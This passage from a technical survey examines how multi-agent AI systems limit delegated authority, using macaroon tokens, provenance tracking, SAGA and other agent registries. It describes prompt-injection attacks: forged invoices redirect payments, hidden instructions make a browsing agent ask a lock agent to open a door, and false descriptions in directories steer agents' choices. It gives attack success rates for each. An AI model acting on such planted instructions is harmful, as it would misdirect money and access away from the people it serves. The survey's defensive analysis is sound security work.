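An agent that created others could give them only powers it had itself, and had to share its allowance with them. Some modern designs have weaker rules about this. Suresh and Gao require that a sub-agent's budget be no larger than its parent's. By itself, that rule would let a parent with a budget of one payment create ten sub-agents with a budget of one payment each.

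A Telescript agent followed a program somebody had written in advance, so reading a shop's catalogue could not give it new instructions. Its permit had to limit what a harmful program could do. A permit for a language model also has to limit what an otherwise harmless agent can do after reading a document that contains harmful instructions.

### Narrowing a token

A macaroon is a token whose holder can restrict its permissions without going back to the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) builds it from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

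Suppose the firm runs a payment gateway that holds a secret key K. To start a token, the gateway chooses an identifier, id, and computes

s0 = HMAC(K, id).

It then adds conditions one at a time, using each code as the key for the next:

s(i) = HMAC(s(i−1), condition i).

The first condition is "pay invoices up to £10,000". The gateway gives the coordinator the identifier, the condition and s1. To have one invoice paid, the coordinator adds three conditions of its own:

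s2 = HMAC(s1, "invoice 4471 only")

s3 = HMAC(s2, "up to £1,200")

s4 = HMAC(s3, "before 17:00").

It sends the payments agent the identifier, all four conditions and s4, and keeps s1 to itself. When the payments agent presents the token, the gateway recomputes the chain from K. The gateway allows the payment if the chain ends in s4 and the payment meets every condition.

The payments agent can't remove the deadline, because that requires s3, which it can't recover from s4. It can't raise the limit by editing the text either, because the gateway would then compute a different final code. It can add "up to £50,000", but the £1,200 condition still applies. Delegated authority can therefore only narrow, even if an attacker fully controls the model.

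Only a service that knows K can check the token, but anyone who knows K can also create tokens, so the firm can't safely give K to the bank to let it check tokens itself. Birgisson and colleagues describe a public-key version that solves this. It is slower (on their test machine, an RSA signature took 458 microseconds, compared with 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC), but neither delay matters much for an agent that takes seconds to choose an action.

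The four conditions don't limit the number of payments, so the agent could pay £1,200 repeatedly until 17:00 unless the gateway records that the agent has used the token. They also don't name an account.

### Binding, expiry and revocation

An ordinary macaroon is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can use it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest adding a condition that the presenter must prove that it holds a particular private key. Dantuluri and Sundi's tokens rely instead on a workload identity, a credential that the computing infrastructure issues to a running program. Neither method helps when an attacker hijacks the agent through a prompt, because the agent still has its own key or identity.

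Short token lifetimes also help against theft and limit how long a hijacked agent can use a token. A macaroon can be set to expire after a few seconds, but the firm may need a longer lifetime if a person has to approve the payment before the agent can use the token.

To revoke a macaroon, the gateway can delete its record of the identifier. Every token derived from the original has the same identifier, so they all stop working at once. This is useful if the coordinator has been hijacked, but too broad if the firm only wants to cut off one sub-agent. In Suresh and Gao's system, each delegation is a separate signed link. Instead of relying on an earlier approval, the gateway follows the links from the sub-agent's token back to the original and checks that each link narrowed the authority and has not been revoked. Revoking a link in the middle therefore disables everything below it and leaves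 the agents above it working.

Suresh and Gao also use the trust score to revoke an agent's powers automatically. The score runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.8. Each refused request multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row lower it to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. By default, the agent loses the power to change anything after the second refusal and all its powers after the third. Each normal action raises the score by only 1% of its distance from 1.

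The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so with the default settings a single refusal would stop the payments agent from paying anyone until it had completed about 79 normal actions. Even an attacker who couldn't steal money could still delay the firm's payments with one hostile invoice.

### Linking an agent to a person

When the payments agent contacts an outside service, the service must check whose authority the agent has. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect to show this. OAuth lets a user give one application limited access to another. OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth, lets a service confirm who has logged in.

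Their design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A service that receives all three can check that the agent acts for a particular person and has permission for the request.

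South and colleagues recommend writing permissions in a structured language that ordinary software can enforce. They consider plain English too ambiguous on its own, since "sensitive data" could mean different things in different contexts. A model could translate a user's instructions into formal rules for the user to check. They did not test how reliably models translate instructions, and a user who can't write the rules may not notice a mistake in them.

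The proposal suits one person and one agent better than a chain of agents. According to *AI Identity*, OAuth is built around a single step of delegation, and no production-ready standard lets every service along a longer chain trace a request back to the person who started it. An outside service might be able to confirm that the firm's finance director authorised the coordinator, but not that this authority was properly passed on to the payments agent.

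### A test of mandatory rules

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework, and tested it against attackers who know the system's design and tools. The attackers can plant text in user requests, tool results and document stores, and supply an agent with hostile instructions, but they can't alter the models or tools directly. The researchers assume that agents don't exceed their authority without a hostile input, so the tests don't cover agents that do so on their own initiative, for example by splitting an invoice.

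SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how much harm it could do, whether its output is private, and whether its output is trustworthy. It also labels agents and document stores. While the agents work on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of which tool or agent passed information to which, and it searches this graph for forbidden paths before each tool call. One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive action if the path to it began with unverified external information. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action, so an attack that nobody anticipated would go through.

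The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Tasks | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 51.4% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 84.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 10.4% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Office workspace | 26.5% | 0% | 0% |
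| Overall | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. These included attacks through poisoned document stores, which succeeded 50% to 80% of the time against an undefended agent. Attacks triggered SEAgent's rules about as often as they succeeded without those rules, so the models were still following the planted instructions and SEAgent was blocking the resulting actions.

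There is much less evidence about attacks between agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them, so they used a case study. In it, a user installs a web-browsing agent whose hidden instructions tell it to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent had labelled the browsing agent as unverified, so it blocked that agent's path through the lock agent to the door. The rule would block this path every time, provided that somebody had labelled the agent correctly.

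The researchers tested whether SEAgent makes an agent less useful by running it on API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks. When they put each task into a single request, SEAgent's share of correct tool calls was about four percentage points higher than the undefended agent's on tasks with one tool or with three or more, but eight points lower on tasks with two. It wrongly blocked two tasks. When they kept the original conversations and turned on SEAgent's memory system, the overall share fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. They call this difference modest, but the share on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

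Both wrongly blocked tasks involved reading Wikipedia and then recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent such errors. That label would also let through instructions that somebody had added to an article.

SEAgent was also tested for usefulness with several agents. It slightly outperformed an undefended system on travel tasks and clearly outperformed it on mortgage tasks. But the labels and rules were turned off because the tools were simulated, so the test measured the effect of the memory system. There is no figure for how many legitimate multi-agent tasks the rules would block.

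In the invoice example, that number could be all of them, because every invoice is unverified information from outside and every payment is a sensitive action. The firm could label its mailbox as trusted, but then the rule would not apply to forged invoices. It could instead have SEAgent ask a person, but that person can click "always allow" for the same path in future, which would also allow forged invoices because they take the same path as real ones.

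### A test of narrowed tokens

Dantuluri and Sundi asked whether developers get this kind of protection without building it themselves. They examined the default settings in three agent frameworks and in the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injected prompt that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority.

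| System | How they checked it | Threats prevented by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected its code | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected its code | None |
| MCP authorisation | Read its specification | Stolen tokens, in part |

The three frameworks had no built-in confinement, so any limits on what a hijacked agent could do had to come from the developer. None of them is presented as an authorisation system. MCP ties each token to one server and allows short-lived tokens, but it has no rule for narrowing authority as it passes from agent to agent. These findings apply to particular versions and default settings, so a company that has added its own controls may be much better protected.

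Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reached a similar conclusion from the code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call, such as the amount and the payee, before carrying it out.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, an enforcement point of about 160 lines of code. It issues a new token at every delegation, and each token is narrower, short-lived and bound to the receiving agent. They compared the broker with a system they had also built, in which every agent shared one powerful token and the model determined what it was allowed to do. All four threats succeeded against that system and none succeeded against the broker. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, rejected 200,000 forged tokens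 and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision.

Random guesses have almost no chance against HMAC, so the forgery result mainly shows that the code has no obvious error in how it checks signatures.

In the simulation described earlier, a compromised sub-agent's average reach fell from 8,100 actions to 1.5, but the size of that reduction depends on how large the researchers made their synthetic environment. With ten times as many possible actions, the reduction would have looked ten times larger. As they point out, the more general result is that the sub-agent could reach only its assigned task, however large the environment was. This follows from the design, so the simulation checks that the code does what they intended.

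Dantuluri and Sundi tested the broker without a language model and did not connect it to any of the frameworks, so the test doesn't show how often a real agent would need an action its token didn't allow. They also sell a product that applies the same principles, so they have a reason to find a gap in the competition. Mellafe Zuvic's partly overlapping audit makes their finding about the frameworks more credible, but nobody has independently reproduced the broker test.

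### Misuse within the granted authority

A hijacked agent may not need extra authority. Suppose a forged version of invoice 4471 asks for £1,200 and gives a thief's account number. The payments agent is the right agent, has a valid token for that invoice and amount, and makes the request before 17:00. The gateway recomputes the codes, finds that every condition holds and sends the money to the thief.

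Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused deputies, but it can block only actions that the token does not authorise, and the token authorises this payment.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request and another, isolated model reads untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to let in their daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. The attacker had added text to the message giving a different ID, so the agent carried out the planned steps with that ID and granted access to the attacker.

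An enforcement point can catch this only if its rules cover that value. SEAgent's rule language can test values, but its main rules use labels because an attacker may control the values.

### Binding the exact values

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) observes that a user who asks an agent to make one specific payment may still have to give it general permission to make payments. The paper proposes PAuth, which authorises the whole transaction, including both the action and its values. PAuth derives this permission from the user's request and leaves none in place after the task.

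Payment companies and their partners have begun to build similar protections. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate containing a hash of the transaction. A hash is a short code computed from the transaction details, so changing the account number would produce a different hash and invalidate the mandate. *Provable Authority* also proposes single-use credentials and a system that reserves part of an overall spending limit before each payment. The overall limit would stop an agent from getting round a £10,000 ceiling by making several smaller payments. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems.

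Mellafe Zuvic tested value checks with ScopeGate, which refuses payments that are unauthorised, too large or repeated. ScopeGate denied a payout that LangChain had carried out under its default settings. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it and allowed all 10 legitimate requests. Ten requests are too few to establish how often it would refuse legitimate ones, because a system that wrongly refused a quarter of them would still pass such a test about 6% of the time.

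This method also needs a reliable source for the exact values. If a person types the account number, the method works well, but the agent saves less labour. If the coordinator copies the number from the invoice reader's report, and a thief supplied that number, the signature or hash protects the thief's number from alteration. A request such as "pay everything due this week" contains no exact values, so the system has to get them from another source.

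### Tracking where the values came from

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two records that an enforcement point needs, one of who gave authority to whom and the other of where each piece of information came from. The forged invoice passes a check against the first record but fails one against the second, because the account number came from a stranger's document.

Suresh and Gao's system makes both checks. The firm marks the payee as a sensitive value and chooses which sources it trusts, such as the user's instructions and the approved supplier list. The system then refuses a payment if the account number appears only in untrusted material, such as an invoice.

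The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, and on 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent. It lowered the attack success rate for both models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and reduced it to zero for GPT-5.4. Agents under attack completed the user's original task at a rate within 4.2 percentage points of the rate without the defence. The researchers ran each condition only once. They also wrote the policies for the benchmark tasks themselves, so a firm writing its own policies should expect more mistakes. Trusting the wrong source would defeat the check. For example, the payment would pass if the coordinator had already saved the thief's account in the supplier list.

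The method also refuses legitimate requests that depend on untrusted information. It would have stopped the attack on the house, but it would also have kept the daughter out, because the owner had asked the agent to take her ID from a message. At the firm, it would likewise refuse the first invoice from a new supplier, or an invoice from a real supplier that had changed banks.

### Asking a person

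A person could review such exceptions. A macaroon can require fresh confirmation from another service, so the gateway could refuse to pay a new account until an approval system confirmed that someone had approved the payment.

Human approval works only if people read what they approve. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who get frequent requests grant permission without looking. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* adds that a single job split among five agents can produce five requests. It also describes approval screens that summarise a series of risky actions in one harmless-sounding sentence, and systems that go ahead if nobody answers in time, which an attacker could exploit on a Friday evening. The threats in that paper are plausible, but they come from a list compiled with AI assistance, which gives no measurements of how often they occur.

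The firm can limit requests by asking only about new or changed accounts. If it pays 40 invoices a day and two have unfamiliar account numbers, somebody makes two decisions instead of 40. But if the screen shows only "Pay invoice 4471, £1,200?", that person has no reason to refuse. The screen has to show that the account has changed, and the person has to call the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

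## Tests of agent registries and admission rules

Calling the supplier works because the firm already has its number. When an unfamiliar agent contacts the firm's invoice reader and claims to act for a supplier, the firm may have nobody to call. An agent registry should give the firm a way to check that claim, but designs called agent registries do quite different things.

A registry can give each agent a unique name, prove who is responsible for it, list its abilities so that others can find it, and refuse or remove it. Proving who is responsible requires checking a person or company, not only a cryptographic key. A registry that does one of these jobs doesn't necessarily do the others. To keep out impostors, the firm mainly needs proof of who is responsible for each agent. To cut off a hijacked agent, it needs a registry that can remove agents and whose removals other software enforces.

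Agent registries predate language models. In the late 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, specified a "white pages" directory of the agents on a platform and a "yellow pages" directory of the services they offered. Recent proposals are designed for agents that deal with strangers, so they put more emphasis on proving who is responsible for an agent.

### IDs for individual agents

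*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an agent's actions to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it). In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the idea by attaching each ID to an "instance", roughly one user's session with a system, because an attacker may have hijacked one session and not another. Each ID contains a unique identifier and some attributes. The attributes they suggest include the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that this one started or that started it.

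The links between agents matter most in a multi-agent system. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user sets up an agent to run telephone scams, and it starts several others, perhaps at different AI companies, to make the calls. If the telephone service records each caller's ID, investigators can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably do the same by tracing internet addresses, so IDs might only save time. The scheme fails if the user runs the agents privately and gives them no IDs, unless the telephone service refuses callers without IDs.

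An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in a deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures expose forgeries. To stop someone from reusing a genuine ID for a different agent, the deployer has to tie the ID to the original agent's outputs. The proposal suggests adapting existing standards for marking where a photograph or document came from for this purpose.

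*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's ID from two things it might carry. "Identity binding" links the agent to a person or company, and "certification" provides claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. The person's name need not be public. An intermediary could hold it and release it only when someone has a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Both papers are proposals and don't test a working system.

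### How SAGA admits an agent

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) built and tested *SAGA*, a system in which a central service called the Provider keeps the registry of agents and decides which agents may contact which others. If the firm and its supplier both used SAGA, the Provider would decide whether their agents could contact each other.

An employee of the supplier first registers as a user, with an email address, a password and a signing key that an outside authority has certified. The Provider has another outside service confirm that the applicant is a real person, so an agent can't sign itself up.

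The employee then registers the supplier's agent, giving its name, device and network address. The agent gets credentials for encrypted connections, a long-term key pair and a batch of one-time key pairs. The agent keeps the private half of each pair, and the Provider gets the public half. The employee signs the record. The Provider checks the signatures, confirms that no other agent has the same name or address, and adds its own signature.

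The firm registers its invoice reader in the same way and writes a contact policy that lists who may contact the agent and how many of its one-time keys each may use.

| Agents that match | One-time keys each |
|---|---|
| billing@supplier.com:invoices | 5 |
| *@supplier.com:* | 2 |

An asterisk matches anything, and the most specific matching rule applies. The supplier's invoice agent therefore gets five keys, and any other agent from that supplier gets two. An agent that matches no rule gets none. The firm can block a particular agent by adding a rule that sets its number to −1.

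To contact the invoice reader, the supplier's agent goes through these steps:

1. It asks the Provider, which checks the policy and the number of keys the agent has left.
2. If the policy allows the contact, the Provider sends the invoice reader's address and one of its one-time public keys, and reduces the number by one.
3. The two agents open an encrypted connection and check each other's certificates. The supplier's agent presents the one-time key and the Provider's signature on its own registration.
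4. Each agent computes the same secret key.
5. The invoice reader uses that key to encrypt a token, which contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the public key of the supplier's agent.
6. The supplier's agent attaches the token to every request. The invoice reader checks that it issued the token to this agent, that the token has not expired and that requests remain on it.

The fourth step uses Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties compute a shared secret without sending it. In this example with small numbers, "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. The invoice reader's one-time private key is 6, so its public key is 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. The private key of the supplier's agent is 15, so its public key is 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19. The invoice reader computes 19⁶ mod 23 and the supplier's agent computes 8¹⁵ mod 23. Both get 2, because both calculations are equivalent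 to 5⁹⁰ mod 23. The Provider sees only the public keys, 8 and 19. Anyone could work out the private keys from numbers this small, but not from keys of the size that SAGA uses.

After this exchange, the agents communicate directly until the token runs out, so the Provider handles far less traffic and doesn't see the messages between them.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

Suppose each token allows 50 requests. The supplier's agent has made 12 when an attacker takes it over, and it may still use three one-time keys. The attacker can make 38 more requests with the current token and then exchange each key for a new token:

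(50 − 12) + 3 × 50 = 188.

If a token allows Q requests, the agent has made u of them, and k keys remain, the attacker can make (Q − u) + kQ requests.

The steps of the protocol support this total only if the attacker controls the agent or has its private keys. The invoice reader ties each token to the agent that received it, so a thief who copied only the token could make no requests. The calculation also assumes that the invoice reader sets the same limit each time, that it has three unused keys in stock, and that the firm doesn't raise the supplier's allowance in the meantime. Each other agent that the supplier's agent is allowed to contact would add its own total.

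Expiry times help if the attacker is slow. If tokens last an hour and the attacker can make 20 requests an hour, each of the four tokens allows at most 20 requests, or 80 in total. But an expired token doesn't shut the attacker out, because the agent can exchange another key for a new token.

If the supplier deactivates the agent, or the firm blocks it, the Provider stops handing out keys and the attacker loses 150 of the 188 requests. The attacker may still be able to make the other 38 with the current token. The SAGA paper treats deactivation as ending that token too, but the invoice reader checks only the token's holder, expiry time and request count, without consulting the Provider. To be safe, the firm would also have to make the invoice reader discard the token.

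Copying the agent wouldn't give an attacker any more requests, because ten copies with the same keys would share the same 188. An attacker who stole the employee's account would gain more, because they could register new agents. Each would match the asterisk rule and get two keys of its own, until the invoice reader ran out of keys. SAGA counters the Sybil attack by tying every agent to a verified person, which makes it hard for one person to pose as many but doesn't stop that person from registering many agents.

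Limiting the number of requests an agent can make only loosely limits the damage it can do, because a single request with a false bank account could misdirect a payment.

### What the tests of SAGA covered

Syros and colleagues modelled the protocol in Verifpal and ProVerif, two programs that check whether an attacker could break a protocol's guarantees. The attacker in the model can intercept and invent any message but can't break the cryptography. They proved that registration and communication between agents are authenticated and that the communication stays secret. The proofs do not cover the contact policy or the counting of requests, which depend on the Provider and the receiving agent behaving correctly.

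Syros and colleagues also ran eight kinds of attack on SAGA. It refused the seven in which an agent lacked a valid credential, used somebody else's, broke a contact policy or tried to register itself. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA let it communicate until the token ran out. They count this as mitigated, since the damage is limited. They explicitly leave out defence against prompt injection, so SAGA would deliver a document with hostile instructions if a permitted agent sent it to the invoice reader.

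In tests on scheduling, email and writing tasks, the protocol added less than 0.6% to the total time, and Syros and colleagues report no effect on how well the agents did the tasks. The cryptography takes at most 7 milliseconds per token, and registration, which happens once, takes about 200 milliseconds.

That percentage was small partly because the models were slow. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) ran similar tasks with newer models in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. Scheduling a meeting took about 9 seconds, and SAGA added about 0.3 seconds, or 3.5% of the total, a delay few firms would mind. Their Provider was also split between the east and west coasts of the United States, which slowed it down.

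Syros and colleagues estimate that a large installation could support about 270 million agents, and report that the Provider handled 100,000 to 200,000 key requests a minute. These figures are consistent if each agent fetches one token a day, since 187,500 requests a minute for 1,440 minutes makes 270 million. If tokens lasted only an hour, the same installation would support about 11 million agents. A firm that wants short-lived tokens for safety therefore needs a Provider with much more capacity. It would also have to write some of the code itself, because according to Laws and colleagues SAGA's code includes neither the backup copies of the Provider nor the splitting of its database that an installation of this size requires.

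### When the registry is compromised

SAGA assumes the Provider is honest. Laws and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SAGA, dropped this assumption and carried out 16 attacks from inside the Provider. They could admit a user without an identity check, copy private data, and let agents contact others that had barred them. They could also discard an owner's order to revoke an agent and send back a false confirmation, so the owner would believe a hijacked agent had been cut off while it was still running.

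Ordinary backup copies protect the Provider if a machine crashes, but not if it returns false information. To tolerate one machine that does so, the researchers kept four copies of the database and used a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, which builds on work by Lamport and colleagues. They also tried two defences with less overhead that detect misbehaviour after it has happened.

| Defence | How it works | Throughput compared with plain SAGA |
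|---|---|---|
| Byzantine copies | The copies must agree on each change | About 1% |
| Monitoring | The cloud operator compares requests with changes in the database | About 95% |
| Auditing | Users send test requests to which they know the right answer | About 85% |

An auditor might register two agents that are not allowed to contact each other, and then check that the Provider keeps them apart. Suppose the auditor runs m such tests every δ seconds, the Provider cheats on a share α of requests, and a test catches cheating with probability q. The average time until the auditor catches the Provider is

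δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m).

An auditor that runs four tests every 15 seconds, and always detects cheating on a tested request, would take about 20 seconds on average to catch a Provider that cheats on 30% of requests. If the Provider cheats on one request in 1,000, the average rises to just over an hour.

The formula treats the tests as a fair sample of everyone's requests. In the experiment the corrupt Provider did attack users indiscriminately, but a real attacker may target only one. A Provider that cheated only the firm would pass every audit anyone else ran. The firm could run its own audits, as long as the Provider couldn't tell the firm's test agents from its working agents.

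Neither auditing nor Byzantine copies can stop a compromised Provider from reading the personal data it stores. For the other attacks, Laws and colleagues suggest splitting the registry so that the most sensitive agents get Byzantine protection and the rest get protection with less overhead. This seems sensible, since even the Byzantine version added only about 2.5 seconds to a task.

### A hierarchy of registries

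Agreeing on a single Provider for all the world's agents would be hard. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several organisations, following the model of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into addresses. Most of the team work at the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain.

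The design has three layers. The Root keeps a list of trusted registries but doesn't record individual agents. Each registry checks and records agents under its own suffix. Resolvers copy the records of the trusted registries and answer searches, such as a search for an agent that can translate contracts. If a company with the domain abc.com registers an agent with the registry atiagent.cn, the agent's full name becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn, so the name shows which registry checked the agent.

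To register, the agent's software creates a key pair and sends the public key to the registry with a description of the agent. The registry checks that the applicant controls the domain, issues certificates and enters the registration in a log where any later change can be detected. Anyone who later finds the agent through a resolver can verify the certificates alone, compare them with the log as well, or do both and also check signed records in the DNS.

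This design lets agents search by ability for agents they don't know, which SAGA does not, but it has no equivalent of SAGA's contact policy. The firm could confirm the name of an agent that contacted its invoice reader, but would have to decide for itself whether to admit that agent.

In tests of a prototype, registration took 58 milliseconds on average and a search took 25. The system handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches a second. These figures show that the software is fast enough, but they give little evidence of whether the registry can identify who is responsible for an agent. The automatic check proves that somebody controls a domain such as abc.com, but not who. The design also allows for reviews of an organisation's identity, which would probably take days. Without such reviews or a limit per owner, one attacker could register 19,000 agents a second.

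Zhang and colleagues did not test the prototype against attacks or measure how long it takes to remove an agent. Removal could be slow because resolvers copy the records only periodically, so they may still list an agent for a while after its registry has removed it. If a whole registry is compromised, the Root can announce this, and resolvers then stop trusting all of its agents, including the honest ones. Whoever runs the Root would have considerable power over the registries below it, and firms in other countries might not want one country's internet authority to hold that power.

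### Directories without a centre

Some designers avoid a central authority. The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, which Laws and colleagues describe but did not test, uses a distributed hash table to spread its directory over many machines. The software computes a number from each entry to determine which machines store it, and any machine can pass a search along towards them. Because nobody controls the whole directory, nobody can be bribed or ordered to alter it.

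When a directory is spread across many machines, nobody can be relied on to remove a rogue agent from it. According to Laws and colleagues, the design does not account for the possibility that some of those machines are compromised. Signatures on the entries would expose forgeries, but a hostile machine could still withhold an entry, or keep supplying an old one after its owner had revoked it. An attacker who joined with enough machines might come to hold every copy of an entry.

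The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) uses decentralised identifiers, which owners create without anyone's permission and prove they control with a private key. This proof is good evidence that the agent calling today is the one that called last month. It does not show whom the agent works for, and as Douceur's result implies, one owner can create as many identifiers as it likes. But once someone has phoned the supplier and confirmed which identifier belongs to it, the firm can recognise the agent from then on without a registry. The CNNIC design can also accept a decentralised identifier as the first part of an agent's name, followed by a registry's suffix.

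### False entries

A directory of agents' abilities is only as reliable as its descriptions, which the agents' owners usually write. The "Deceptive Resumes" experiment showed that one altered description can affect a planner, and a later experiment found that signatures help little.

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studied catalogues of software packages where, as in agent directories, publishers describe their own products. An agent had to choose between two packages, and one package's description made a false claim about the other, for example that its developers had stopped working on it. The attack used no hidden instructions or forged accounts. The agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases. When that package carried a valid signature, the agent chose it in 69 cases, and half of its replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.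 Telling the agent that each description was only the publisher's own statement made no difference. Thirteen other agents chose the dishonest publisher's package in about half of their decisions, though the rate for individual models ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

One remedy is to check whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. A publisher may describe its own package but may not say that a competitor's has been discontinued. Software that applied this rule stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and disrupted none of 348 honest choices. An agent registry could probably apply the same rule, since it already records who submitted each entry, but nobody seems to have tried this. The rule doesn't catch publishers who lie about their own products, and they may well be more common in an agent directory than those who lie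 about competitors.

Independent certificates, the obvious way to check what owners write about their own agents, can be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The websites it certified were less trustworthy than those without a certificate, presumably because dishonest sites had more to gain from looking respectable.

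### Registered agents that misbehave

Even a truthful registry entry doesn't show that an agent will behave well. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent correctly registered under their own design may still misuse its tools or break rules. A registry helps the firm keep out unadmitted agents and impostors, but an agent is still properly registered if someone hijacks it or it oversteps its task.

Registration deals better with forgotten agents. In the CNNIC design, each registration has an expiry date, so an agent eventually disappears from searches if nobody renews it. In SAGA, an agent whose owner stops supplying one-time keys becomes unreachable once other agents have used up the remaining keys and their tokens have run out. The firm's old invoice reader could still log in to the mailbox, though, because the registry doesn't control access to it.

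The usual argument for registration is that it establishes who is responsible for an agent. If the supplier's agent starts sending forged invoices at night, the firm can look up who can switch it off and, later, which company to claim against. Other firms may be receiving forged invoices from the same agent. In another scenario from Chan and colleagues, several services, none of which would have seen the whole pattern alone, report the same ID to the company running an agent. The company then investigates and shuts the agent down.

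This argument is convincing for honest owners with something to lose, who are also the most likely to register accurately. It is weaker for criminals, who may register with a stolen identity or through a company with no assets. It also doesn't settle who is to blame. If an attacker hijacked the supplier's agent, the registered owner is another victim, though still the right person to call.

### Privacy

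A register that makes agents accountable also makes their users traceable. Chan and colleagues compare IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. An agent that shops, books appointments and answers letters for one person leaves a detailed record of that person's life under a single ID. Companies could use that record to rank users and unfairly turn some away, and a government could demand the names behind the IDs. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues add that people who fear exposure may be less willing to blow the whistle.

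SAGA's Provider would hold much of this information, including each user's email address and each agent's device and network address. Because agents return to it for new keys, it also learns who deals with whom and roughly how often, but not what they discuss.

Splitting up the information reduces the danger. The firm needs to know that somebody has verified the supplier, but a website selling train tickets may only need to know that a real person is behind the agent. Chan and colleagues would therefore initially limit IDs to uses with serious consequences, such as large payments and contact with people. They recommend still letting agents without an ID use services.

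### Agents that never register

The people whose agents most need watching have the least reason to register them. Supporters of registries reply that others can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, or that a government can require certain services, such as banks, to ask agents for an ID.

Refusing unregistered agents works better when more honest agents have registered. Suppose a website receives 1,000 agents a day, of which 10 are hostile and unregistered. If 300 of the 990 honest agents are registered, refusing all unregistered agents also turns away 690 honest ones. If 940 are registered, it turns away only 50. Few websites would turn away 690 honest agents to stop 10 hostile ones, so early on they have little reason to require registration, and owners then have little reason to register their agents.

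A softer rule can avoid this problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that services limit how fast agents without IDs can make requests, which makes registration worthwhile without shutting anyone out. Secure web connections spread in a similar way. Browsers began to warn users about sites without them, though no authority forced websites to adopt them.

On a website that serves both people and agents, an unregistered agent can pose as a person. Tests to tell the two apart are unreliable and will probably become less reliable as agents improve. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate entrance that requires an ID and offers faster service to attract them. Even then, the owner of a registered agent could lend out the agent's ID, or buy something for someone whose agent would not be admitted.

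The firm is in a better position than most websites because it deals with only a few dozen suppliers and knows them all. It can set its invoice reader to accept messages only from their registered agents, and it would lose little by refusing everyone else. But its mailbox still accepts documents from anyone, so an attacker can email a forged invoice without using an agent.

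## Measurements and surveys of agents in use

A firm can count its own agents and has a list of its suppliers, but nobody has a list of all the agents on the internet. Researchers therefore scan for the servers that agents use, download public registries and send websites test requests under an agent's name. These methods give good evidence of missing identity checks but much weaker evidence of harm, because a scan can show that anyone could misuse a server, but not whether anyone has.

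### Public tool servers

Agents often reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If a firm's MCP server is on the public internet and requires no credential, it cannot distinguish the firm's agents from a stranger's. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for MCP servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The searches produced 28,715 addresses, of which 7,973 responded correctly to an MCP greeting. Two researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found one false positive.

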